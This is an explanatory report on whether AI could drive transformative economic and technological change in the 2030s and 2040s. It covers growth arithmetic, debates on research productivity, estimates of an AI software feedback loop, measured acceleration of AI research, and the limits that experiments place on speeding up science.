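# Could AI bring transformative technology in the 2030s and 2040s?

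## What would count as transformative, and how fast has technology moved so far?

Transformative technology changes material life about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, when steam, and later electricity and engines, took over work done by people and animals. Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) could change life that much by the 2040s. In the optimistic argument, AI speeds up AI research, better AI speeds up the rest of science, science yields new materials and cheaper energy, and capable robots run factories that build more factories. A delay at any step would also delay the later ones.

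As of December 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. AI's progress in physical work lags behind. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review by the economists Trammell and Korinek (2023, revised 2025), describes progress in robotics as slower but continuing. Judging whether such abilities are changing material life requires looking at prices, output and time.

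### Growth arithmetic

The broadest measure is output, the value of all goods and services an economy produces in a year. Output per person is a rough measure of average income. Because growth compounds, a modest difference in the yearly growth rate becomes a large difference in income within a generation.

| Yearly growth in output per person | Doubling time | Income after 10 years | Income after 25 years |
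| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 35 years | 1.2 times today's | 1.6 times today's |
| 5% | 14 years | 1.6 times | 3.4 times |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 2.6 times | 10.8 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 times | about 700 times |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,024 times | about 34 million times |

If income grows at a yearly rate g, then after n years it is (1 + g)ⁿ times its starting level. When growth is slow, the doubling time in years is roughly 70 divided by the yearly percentage, so income growing 2% a year doubles in about 35 years. This shortcut is less accurate at high rates. For 30% growth it gives 2.3 years, while the true figure is 2.6.

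Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defines explosive growth as world output rising by more than 30% a year, about ten times the usual 3%. This definition uses total output, while the table uses output per person, but at 30% a year population growth makes little difference. In a shorter companion piece, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), Davidson explains that at ten times the speed, a century's progress would take a decade. For example, the electrification of factories and homes in Britain and the United States, which took from 1880 to 1950, would have taken seven years.

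Trammell and Korinek define transformative AI by its mechanism, as AI that makes capital (machines, buildings, software) such a good substitute for human labor that accumulating capital can drive growth on its own. An economy could meet that test some time before measured growth sped up.

Annual growth could also fall between 2% and 30%. China grew at close to 10% a year for three decades after 1980, mostly by adopting technology that richer countries already had. No country at the technological frontier has sustained anything close to that rate, and even 5% a year there would be a historic break. Forecasts of AI's effect cover most of this range, from 0.5% in total over a decade to 10–20% a year, according to Markus' Academy's *The Impact of AI on US Productivity* (2026).

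### The long-run record

The table's top row describes US growth over about the past 150 years. Fernald (2016), an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, estimates that US output per person grew about 2% a year on average from 1870 to 2007. Gordon (2012), in *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?*, finds that the fastest doubling of output per person took 28 years, from 1929 to 1957, or 2.5% a year.

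Growth was far slower before the Industrial Revolution. Gordon estimates that growth in Britain, then the leading economy, averaged about 0.2% a year over the four centuries to 1700. So the leading economy's growth rate has already risen tenfold once, and explosive growth would be another increase of about that size.

Davidson emphasizes this longer history. Ten thousand years ago, on very uncertain estimates, world output took some 3,000 years to double. Many growth economists explain the acceleration since then by a loop in which new ideas fed more people and more people had more ideas. The loop broke around 1880, when richer families began having fewer children, and growth in the leading economies has been roughly steady since. If AI systems could do the work of researchers, more output would again pay for more researchers. A simple curve fitted to the whole record has world output reaching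 infinity by 2047, which is impossible, so the curve shouldn't be extrapolated literally. But the history does weaken the assumption that growth must stay near 2% a year.

Averages for a whole economy also combine fields that have moved at very different speeds. The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, a pattern known as Moore's law. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) treats this growth as steady up to 2014. That is 41% a year, or a three-million-fold gain from 1971 to 2014. Gene sequencing improved even faster. *Building Taller Ladders*, by the economic historian Mokyr (2018), reports that the cost of reading one human genome fell from $95 million in 2001 to about $1,250 in 2015, halving roughly every ten months.

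Airliners also got faster quickly for a time, but then their speeds stopped rising. The first US commercial airline flight, in 1926, carried mail at 90 miles an hour, and by 1958 the Boeing 707 carried passengers at 550, a gain of nearly 6% a year. Gordon points out that airliners have since become slightly slower, to save fuel. Had the earlier pace continued, they would now cruise at about 25,000 miles an hour, roughly the speed a rocket needs to escape the Earth. Chips and sequencers handle information, using parts that engineers can keep shrinking, while an airliner has to push air out of the way. Much of the disagreement about the 2030s and 2040s is about whether energy, materials and robots will keep improving quickly, as chips have, or level off, as airliners did.

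### Gordon and Mokyr on the great inventions

Robert Gordon, of Northwestern University, thinks the fast growth of the twentieth century was a one-off. He divides modern growth into three industrial revolutions: steam and railroads (1750–1830), then electricity, the internal combustion engine and running water (1870–1900), then computers and the internet (from 1960). The second improved daily life by far the most. In 1885 the average North Carolina housewife walked 148 miles a year carrying a total of 35 tons of water. Running water ended that chore, but this gain could happen only once, as could the gains from heating houses to a comfortable temperature and moving a population from farms to cities.

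Gordon's statistical evidence is the growth of US labor productivity, meaning output per hour of work. It averaged 2.3% a year from 1891 to 1972, while the country was absorbing the second revolution, and then 1.4% until 1996. Computers lifted it to 2.5%, but only for eight years, and then it fell back to 1.3%. Gordon also asks audiences to choose between giving up everything invented since 2002 and giving up running water and indoor toilets, and they laugh because the choice is so easy. *The Demise of U.S. Economic Growth* (Gordon, 2014) forecasts that output per person will grow 0.9% a year for the 25 to 40 years after 2007. Part of that slowdown comes from what Gordon calls headwinds, which are unrelated to invention and include an aging population and stalled gains in education.

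The once-only argument is hard to dispute for any particular invention, but it is weaker as a claim about what improvements remain, because it cannot rule out kinds that nobody has had yet. Cooking, cleaning, building and nursing still need human hands in 2026, and a machine that did them cheaply would be as new as the water pipe once was.

Joel Mokyr, Gordon's colleague at Northwestern and a winner of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, has been answering him for more than a decade. Mokyr argues that science lets inventors reach beyond the low-hanging fruit that pessimists say has already been picked. Technology gives scientists better instruments, which lead to discoveries and then to new technology, often in a quite different field. Mokyr (2014), in *Secular Stagnation*, gives the example of the barometer, which Evangelista Torricelli invented in 1643, and the vacuum pump. Together they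 established that air has weight and that a vacuum can exist, and engineers used both facts in the first steam engines. Better microscopes similarly helped establish the germ theory of disease.

AI fits this account as another instrument, and a very general one. In 2018 Mokyr thought AI might become the world's most effective research assistant even if it never became the best researcher. In his Nobel lecture, *The Past and Future of Innovation*, Mokyr (2025) called it "a fabulous RA", and his main worry had become whether political institutions can adapt when technology changes this fast.

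Mokyr makes a good case that the loop exists, but he gives no rate for it, and the historical examples are slow. Denis Papin's model steam engine dates from 1707, 64 years after the barometer. In 2014 Mokyr also wrote that the technological tailwind was "more like a tornado", but it was hard to find in the data of the time. In *Why Has Economic Growth Slowed When Innovation Appears to be Accelerating?*, Gordon (2018) measured US growth of 1.4% a year for 2006–16, against 3.2% for 1970–2006, and attributed half of the fall to slower productivity growth. Mokyr answers that output statistics suit an economy of steel and wheat and miss much of the value of digital goods that cost almost nothing to copy.

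Gordon has a bet on this question with the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who wagered that US productivity growth outside farming would average more than 1.8% a year through the 2020s, up from 1.1% in the 2010s. Geekway's *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, written by a business partner of Brynjolfsson, gives the terms. Productivity grew 2.4% over the year to the third quarter of 2026 and has grown by an average of 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Brynjolfsson is therefore ahead, with about three years left. But even if he wins comfortably, US growth could still be in the top row of the growth table.

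### Research productivity

Bloom and colleagues put numbers on the low-hanging fruit. They start from an identity:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Research productivity is the progress gained from a given amount of research effort. If it were constant, a fixed number of researchers could keep a technology improving at the same percentage rate forever, and twice as many would double the rate. To test whether it is constant, Bloom and colleagues needed to measure both progress and effort.

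For chips, progress means the steady growth in transistor counts, and research effort means the number of researchers that the industry's research spending could have hired. That number is the combined research spending of some 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, divided by the average pay of college-educated men. It rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 while transistor counts kept growing at the same rate, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year. Narrower and broader ways of counting the industry's spending give factors from 8 to 26. At the central estimate of 18, each doubling of transistor counts took about 14% more research than the one before.

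A single technology might be running out of room for improvement while new ones take its place, so they repeated the calculation for the whole US economy. They measured progress as growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labor and capital do not explain. Since the 1930s, research effort has risen 23-fold while progress has slowed a little, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41, or 5.1% a year. For crop yields, the decline was about 5% a year.

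A commentator in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* disputed the word "harder", finding it odd to treat constant percentage growth as the natural baseline. Going from 32 million times the 1970 chip density to 64 million times is a much bigger step than the first doubling, and unsurprisingly takes more people. Bloom and colleagues partly concede this, writing that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Their finding still matters because living standards depend on percentage growth. A more serious problem is that the ratio would also fall if many of the added researchers were duplicating each other's work. Bloom and colleagues tested a modest allowance for duplication and still found a decline.

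Growth of 2% a year has depended on a research workforce that keeps expanding. AI could provide that expansion without more people. But US growth did not accelerate between the 1930s and the 2000s, even though research effort rose 23-fold.

### The learning curve

Invention is only part of how technology gets cheaper. Manufacturers also improve by making things, and the learning curve describes the result: a product's unit cost falls by a regular percentage with each doubling of the total ever made. The engineer Theodore Wright described the pattern in aircraft factories in 1936. As a formula,

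C(x) = C₁ · x⁻ᵇ

where x is the total number of units made so far, C(x) is the cost of the latest unit, C₁ is the cost of the first, and b sets how steep the curve is. Each doubling of x cuts the cost by the fraction 1 − 2⁻ᵇ, known as the learning rate.

Suppose a robot costs $100,000 when its makers have built 1,000 of them, and the learning rate is 20% (b is then about 0.32). The cost is $80,000 at 2,000 robots, $64,000 at 4,000 and $51,200 at 8,000. The formula does not include time, so the cost halves in about three years if the total doubles every year, and in about fifteen if it doubles every five years. Solar panels and batteries are the best-known recent examples of fast doubling. The curve is a regularity in past data, though, and it does not cover inputs such as land or permits, which do not get cheaper with practice.

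### Four signs to watch

If Mokyr is right that output statistics miss a lot, they should not be the only test. Each physical field also needs its own sign of transformation that an outsider could check. The thresholds below are judgments, set high enough that ordinary progress probably wouldn't reach them by the 2040s.

| Field | Sign | What would count as transformation | A measure that could mislead |
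| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Energy | Delivered price of electricity, after inflation | It halves within a decade for homes and factories | The cost of power at the solar farm or plant |
| Robotics | Share of physical work done by robots, in hours | More than half | Robots sold, or tasks shown in demonstrations |
| Materials | Years from discovery to mass production | Under five, for several important materials | Number of new materials identified |
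| Whole economy | Growth in output per person in a rich country | 5% a year or more, for at least five years | One year's rebound from a recession |

The delivered price of electricity includes wires, storage and backup, which customers pay for however cheap generation becomes. For robots, hours of work matter more than the number of machines, because people still do most physical work even though General Motors installed the first industrial robot in 1961. Headline numbers are an especially poor guide in materials. Mokyr's Nobel lecture credits GNoME, a Google DeepMind system, with identifying 2.2 million new crystal structures, but a structure in a database is far from being a product that a factory can buy by the ton. The 5% threshold for output growth is twice the growth rate during the fastest doubling in the American record.

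## Can AI speed up its own development?

AI already does a large part of the work in AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. It is less clear whether this help compounds. Better AI could produce its successor sooner, and that successor could produce the next one sooner still. Or each improvement could take so much more effort than the last that progress soon stops speeding up.

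Outside evaluators estimated in late 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. It is much less certain that progress would keep accelerating without ever more chips and people, and the best current estimates are split on whether it would.

### The inputs to AI progress

AI developers combine four inputs: chips, algorithms, data and researchers.

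Chips provide computing power, or compute. Developers use it to train new models, to test ideas for better ones in experiments, and to run finished models. Algorithms are the methods for training and running models, and better ones achieve the same result with less compute. For example, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2026, better algorithms had cut the compute needed to train a model that matches GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700, or about 2.5-fold a year.

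Training data used to be mostly text from the internet. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 the supply of such text will grow too slowly to sustain even the current pace of progress. In mathematics and coding, developers have partly worked around this by having models attempt problems and learn from whether the attempts succeed. That approach also suits AI research, because an agent can change a training method and quickly test whether the change helped, whereas feedback in biology is slower and noisier.

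Researchers decide what to try, write the code, run the experiments and interpret the results. AI can add to this labor almost at once, because a developer can run a new model on chips it already owns. Adding more chips takes years of manufacturing and construction.

### The software feedback loop

In this context, software means everything that goes into an AI model apart from the chips, including algorithms, data, code and the organization of research. The software feedback loop has four steps:

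1. Researchers, human and AI, find an improvement in the software.
2. The improvement makes AI models more capable, or cheaper to run.
3. The developer sets the improved models to work on AI research, which increases the total research effort.
4. The larger effort finds the next improvement.

The increase in step 3 could be enormous. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. AI agents produce roughly 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours, so the chips could do the work of 20 million researchers (plausibly 2 million to 200 million), compared with the thousands that leading developers employ. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models, and that OpenAI would stop using the chips to serve customers.

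Diminishing returns work against the loop. As Bloom and colleagues found for computer chips, each doubling of progress has tended to take more research than the one before. Whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends on the returns to research effort, written r, which is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The loop speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

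Chan and colleagues use a standard formula from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = E^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is software quality, dA/dt is how fast it is improving, and E is research effort. The exponent λ describes how much discovery speeds up when more researchers work at the same time, β describes how quickly improvements get harder to find, and r = λ/β.

Suppose that machines can do all of the research at a competitive cost (full automation) and that the stock of chips is fixed. If software becomes twice as good, the same chips supply twice as much research labor, so E rises in proportion to A. Each doubling of software quality therefore takes 2^−(λ − β) times as long as the last.

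Suppose twice as many researchers make twice as much progress in a given month (λ = 1). With r = 1.5, β is 0.67 and each doubling takes about 21% less time than the one before. With r = 0.8, β is 1.25 and each doubling takes about 19% more. The table assumes, for illustration, that the first doubling takes six months.

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fifth | Total for five doublings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
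| 1.5 | 6 months | 4.8 months | 3.8 months | 2.4 months | 20 months |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 30 months |
| 0.8 | 6 months | 7.1 months | 8.5 months | 12 months | 44 months |

Even at r = 0.8, software becomes 32 times better in under four years. At r = 1.5, the doubling times shrink so fast that software quality would become infinite within 29 months. That can't happen, so r has to drop below 1 at some point, as software approaches physical limits. Nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

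### Estimates of r

The most useful estimates of r for AI come from 2025 work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, which Chan and colleagues draw on in their 2026 paper. Ho and Whitfill compared past gains in software efficiency with the growth of research effort in three subfields of AI, measuring effort by the number of different authors who had published in each subfield. Their central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9.

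The 90% intervals are wide: 0.7 to 2.1 in one subfield, 0.4 to 2.7 in another and 1.1 to 3.2 in the third. Only the third interval rules out a loop that slows down. Counting authors is also a crude way to measure effort, because it misses companies that don't publish and people in neighboring fields whose ideas contributed.

A more serious problem is that compute grew rapidly over the same period. Some algorithms help mainly in very large training runs, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have required more chips. If so, r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training run, such as better ways of using tools, and counting those would raise r.

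Chan and colleagues average the central estimates for the three subfields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With those values, each doubling would take 76% as long as the last. If the doubling time started at 4.5 months, software progress would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half of full automation.

That timetable is sensitive to its inputs. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of discovery, while in growth models it usually less than doubles, because researchers duplicate each other's work. With the same r but λ = 1, reaching the tenfold speedup would take about 23 months. The GPT-2 figures give a starting doubling time of about nine months rather than 4.5, which would double either estimate. Progress would still accelerate with any of these changes, unless r were below 1 or something the formula leaves out were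 in short supply.

### Is AI progress already accelerating?

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can finish. METR records or estimates how long each task in a set of software and research tasks takes skilled people, then has the model attempt the same tasks. The model's time horizon is the length, in human working time, of the tasks it completes in half of its attempts. In January 2026 METR expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 to keep up with better models.

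Chan and colleagues report that time horizons doubled about every seven months at first and about every three months since 2024. But the newest models pass nearly all of the tasks, so their horizons are hard to estimate. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by Ajeya Cotra of METR (2026), gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concludes that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. A 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can replace a person for 12 hours, since the model fails half of the tasks of that length and real jobs rarely come with a clear test of success.

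*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, tested for acceleration more formally. It used four measures: METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, an index based on WeirdML (a set of programming problems), and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data, from a straight line to one that shoots up to infinity. It then checked which best predicted later results, so a curve that merely bent to fit the earlier data would do badly.

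Progress had accelerated on three of the four measures. Two straight lines fit the data best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as earlier models. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering. WeirdML, the fourth measure, showed no acceleration, perhaps because it allows models only five attempts and no outside tools. The other three focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where developers can easily check answers and train models on them. The acceleration is weak evidence for the software feedback loop, because a new way of training and running models is enough to explain it.

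METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides more direct evidence. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the method. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing and AI use. They then compared the pace of improvement since October 2025 with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025.

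On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR estimated that progress overall had sped up by a factor of about two, and would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, on these figures, AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast.

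This is the best evidence so far that AI has started to speed up its own development significantly, but outsiders can't fully check it. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. When METR included models from all developers, the speedup was only 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the estimate also depends on unreleased models. With public models alone, it had been about 1.7, and a single jump at the release of Claude Mythos could explain that figure. The index covers well-specified tasks, so it may also overstate gains in messier research work.

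OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varies widely by task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. These rates cover only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over. They will understate the agents' progress if researchers hand over harder tasks as agents improve, and overstate it if researchers learn to avoid the agents' weak spots.

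### Why doubling researchers' output does not double the pace

AI can make researchers much faster without raising the value of their work as much. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI tools but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Lines of code are an even worse measure of productivity, because AI may write more than twice as much code as a person would for the same function, and people now use it to write low-stakes code they would once have skipped (METR, July 2026).

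Even if researchers' useful output does double, overall AI progress would speed up much less, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Researchers need compute to test their ideas. If experiments and labor matter equally, doubling labor alone makes software improve √2, or about 1.41, times as fast. Developers also improve AI by training models on more chips. If software and training compute each contribute half of total progress, 41% faster software progress makes total progress only about 21% faster. If software contributes two-thirds, total progress is about 28% faster.

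Cotra works backward from METR's estimate to see what it requires. To double the pace of overall progress, software has to improve two to three times as fast, which takes four to nine times as much research labor. Sustaining that pace takes even more labor, because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. Cotra's rough guess is that AI must now be speeding up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold.

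Anthropic's staff informally report about a twelvefold gain. Respondents in METR's survey, however, thought that as of March 2026 AI had only doubled the value of their work. Before METR's assessment, Todd likewise judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress a lot. Either AI became far more useful within a few months, at least inside Anthropic, or some of these numbers are wrong, and the redactions make it hard to tell which.

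### Scarce chips and slow training runs

The computing power needed for experiments may be the tightest limit on the loop. Millions of AI researchers could propose ideas, but they would share the same chips for testing them. If experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, the limited data that Chan and colleagues cite suggest that the loop can't produce runaway progress. Better algorithms wouldn't solve the problem by themselves, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training runs by the same proportion.

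Optimists reply that small experiments already predict a good deal about large models, and that AI researchers could get better at making these predictions and choosing which experiments to run. Skeptics answer that some ideas work well in small models but fail in large ones. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed and say more data is needed to settle the question.

Growth in the chip supply has slowed. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Few industries have ever grown this fast, but AI progress has come to rely on such growth, and shortages of money or electricity could slow it further. Epoch AI estimates that capacity for running AI agents grew faster, by 4.6-fold over the year to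 mid-2026, largely because of newer chips. In the near term, developers may therefore find it easier to run more AI researchers than to provide the computing power they need for experiments.

Training time is another limit, because the largest runs can take three months or more. In the table's r = 1.5 row, the tenth doubling would take about three weeks, far less than one such run. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time needed to complete the loop once the generation time. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, progress can still be very fast, but it can't become infinite by a fixed date, however large the gain from each cycle. Developers can shorten the generation time by improving an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch, or by making training more efficient. Nobody has shown how much either method can shorten it.

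### Efficiency and capability

The formula for r also assumes that AI can do every research task. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, drops this assumption and separates two kinds of progress that a single measure of software quality combines. Efficiency gains yield more research from the same chips on tasks that AI can already do, while capability gains expand the set of tasks it can do.

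Tadepalli illustrates the difference with Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's early GPT models. If a single number could measure research labor, a large enough crowd of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford. That seems unlikely, and it seems just as unlikely for a crowd of mediocre AI researchers.

In Tadepalli's model, research consists of many tasks, and doing more of one only partly makes up for doing less of another. Tadepalli sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.61, which makes substitution fairly hard. If AI could do half of the tasks, even unlimited chips would raise research output only about sixfold, because human researchers would still have to do the other half. If AI could do 90% of the tasks, the ceiling would be more than 350 times the human-only level. Efficiency gains alone therefore eventually stall,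 and so do capability gains alone, because they spread the same chips over more and more tasks.

A self-sustaining acceleration therefore needs returns above 1 on both measures. Tadepalli estimated them from data on recent progress, using METR's time horizons for capability and published estimates of algorithmic progress for efficiency:

| Kind of progress | Central estimate of returns | 95% interval |
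| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Progress accelerated without extra chips or people in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. The result depends most on how fast efficiency is improving, and existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. Acceleration was self-sustaining in 85% of the simulations with the fastest fifth of efficiency progress and in none of those with the slowest fifth. The model leaves out compute for experiments and for training, so the true chance is probably lower than 49% if either is a tight constraint.

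In the model, progress can accelerate indefinitely even if AI never automates the last task, as long as the share of human-only tasks shrinks fast enough. This is a useful answer to the objection that AI will always lack some research skill. But the condition is demanding, because the remaining tasks may be the hardest to automate. In its September 2026 report, also titled *Research acceleration*, OpenAI said that people still set research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

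Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. In their model, this requires a one-point rise in the ECI to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They estimate from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. AI can therefore speed up research, as METR found at Anthropic, even if the speedup can't sustain itself with a fixed supply of chips and people. Their estimate is rough, and they think the figure has been rising.

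They also warn that an acceleration could be narrow. AI that gets rapidly better at finding more efficient training methods, or at passing the tests that AI developers use, won't necessarily improve as fast at other valuable work. A laboratory chemist, for example, would benefit only to the extent that better AI research also produces AI better at chemistry.

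## How much faster can science go when experiments take time?

Even if AI were as good at chemistry as it is at programming, it would still have to wait for reactions to finish, cells to grow and patients to respond to treatment. Some researchers expect AI to speed up science at least tenfold anyway. Others calculate that faster thinking alone would make a typical biomedical project only about three times as fast.

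### A century of progress in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

Human research effort grows about 4% a year worldwide. One estimate for AI combines two trends: the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, and the supply of chips for running models grows about 2.5-fold. Together these let developers run about 25 times as many equally able models each year as the year before. The cost trend is based on prices. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in late 2022, and less than three years later a model that scored higher on a test of general knowledge cost about $0.04. Because the comparison relies on that test, the trend may overstate how quickly research labor is getting cheaper.

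They next assume that AI will match humanity's total research labor, which they think is likely within two decades and possible within one. They also assume that AI research effort keeps growing after that. In their conservative scenario, electricity shortages stop training runs from getting bigger and there is no software feedback loop, but AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-millionfold in a decade. In their aggressive scenario, it keeps growing 25-fold a year.

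To turn effort into progress, they use the same kind of formula as Chan and colleagues, applied to technology as a whole:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. With λ set at 0.75, 100 times as many researchers make research only about 30 times as fast. β is set at 2.4 to reflect falling research productivity. These values give an r of about 0.31, far below the estimates for AI software.

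Progress at ten times the normal rate then requires an immediate 21.5-fold jump in research effort (10 to the power 1/0.75). Effort must also grow 40% a year, or 29-fold over the decade, to make up for ideas getting harder to find. Together, these require about a 600-fold increase. If effort grows steadily instead of jumping, it must double every year, for a total increase of about a thousandfold. The conservative scenario far exceeds this and yields more than 300 years' worth of progress. Returns diminish so severely, though, that 10,000 times the required effort yields only about three times the required progress.

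The calculation so far leaves out experiments and equipment. To account for them, MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the required research effort tenfold, to 10,000 times today's level. That adjustment is a judgment, and the result depends heavily on it. In a footnote they try a harsher assumption, suggested by the economist Philip Trammell, in which AI researchers do the parallel work first, until almost nothing is left except experiments that must be done in sequence. Each tenfold increase in effort then adds a fixed amount to the pace of progress instead of multiplying it.

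Under that assumption, ten million times the effort makes technology improve about 13 times as fast as now. But effort reaches that level only at the end of the decade. If it builds up at a steady rate, the same formula gives an average of about seven times today's pace, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that, on this assumption, the case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear.

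They also point out that overall progress is an average across fields. Even if medicine and particle physics stood still, mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could advance enough to produce a century's worth of progress overall. The average could rise this way, but a century of progress in mathematics wouldn't by itself make electricity cheaper or build a house.

### Amodei's limits on intelligence

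In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, arrives at a similar figure for biology by a different route. The essay imagines millions of copies of an AI system that is smarter than a Nobel prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. It then lists five things that would still hold the system back:

- The speed of the outside world: cells and animals develop at their own pace, and many experiments build on the results of earlier ones.
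- The need for data: particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Intrinsic complexity: some systems are so chaotic that even a vastly better computer could predict them only slightly further ahead.
- Constraints from humans: laws, habits and institutions slow down even technologies that work, such as nuclear power.
- Physical laws: nothing travels faster than light, and a chip can hold only so many transistors.

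Amodei expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time, though not around physical laws. For example, it might invent a test on cells that replaces a test on animals.

Amodei's estimate for biology rests on the claim that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in the field. These discoveries are usually new tools, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. He thinks that more talented researchers could make them at least ten times as often. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have been made earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene editor. Since most of these discoveries don't depend on each other, AI could pursue many at once. The result would be 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years.

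Amodei is very skeptical that a century of progress could fit into a single year, because researchers would have to get too many experiments and instrument designs right the first time. The argument for a tenfold speedup is plausible but relies heavily on hindsight, which makes it easy to think that a discovery could have come sooner.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job helps only as much as the other parts allow. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, then

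overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose 70% of a ten-year research project is thinking and 30% is waiting for experiments. AI that thinks 100 times as fast cuts the seven years of thinking to less than a month. The experiments still take three years, so the project takes 3.07 years, a speedup of about 3.3 times. AI that thinks ten times as fast would cut the project to 3.7 years, and infinitely fast AI would cut it to three.

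Experiments are the weak link here because they are hard to speed up and limit everything that depends on them. To finish the ten-year project in one year, the researchers would also have to run their experiments 3.2 times as fast. Economists apply the same arithmetic to whole economies.

Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, provide some evidence on the 70%. They asked eight senior biomedical researchers about projects they had led, which took six years on average. Thinking tasks took up 73% of the time. But that category includes ethics approval and publication, where much of the time is spent waiting for other people. In one study they cite, peer review took 17 weeks, although each reviewer spent only about six hours per round. AI can remove that wait only if journals change how they work.

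They also modeled a three-year project with 24 months of thinking, 9 months of laboratory work that machines could speed up, and 3 months of biological waiting that nothing could shorten. The table gives the project's length in months.

| Speed of laboratory work | Thinking at today's speed | Thinking 2 times as fast | Thinking 100 times as fast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Today's | 36 | 24 | 12.2 |
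| 2 times as fast | 31.5 | 19.5 | 7.7 |
| 25 times as fast | 27.4 | 15.4 | 3.6 |

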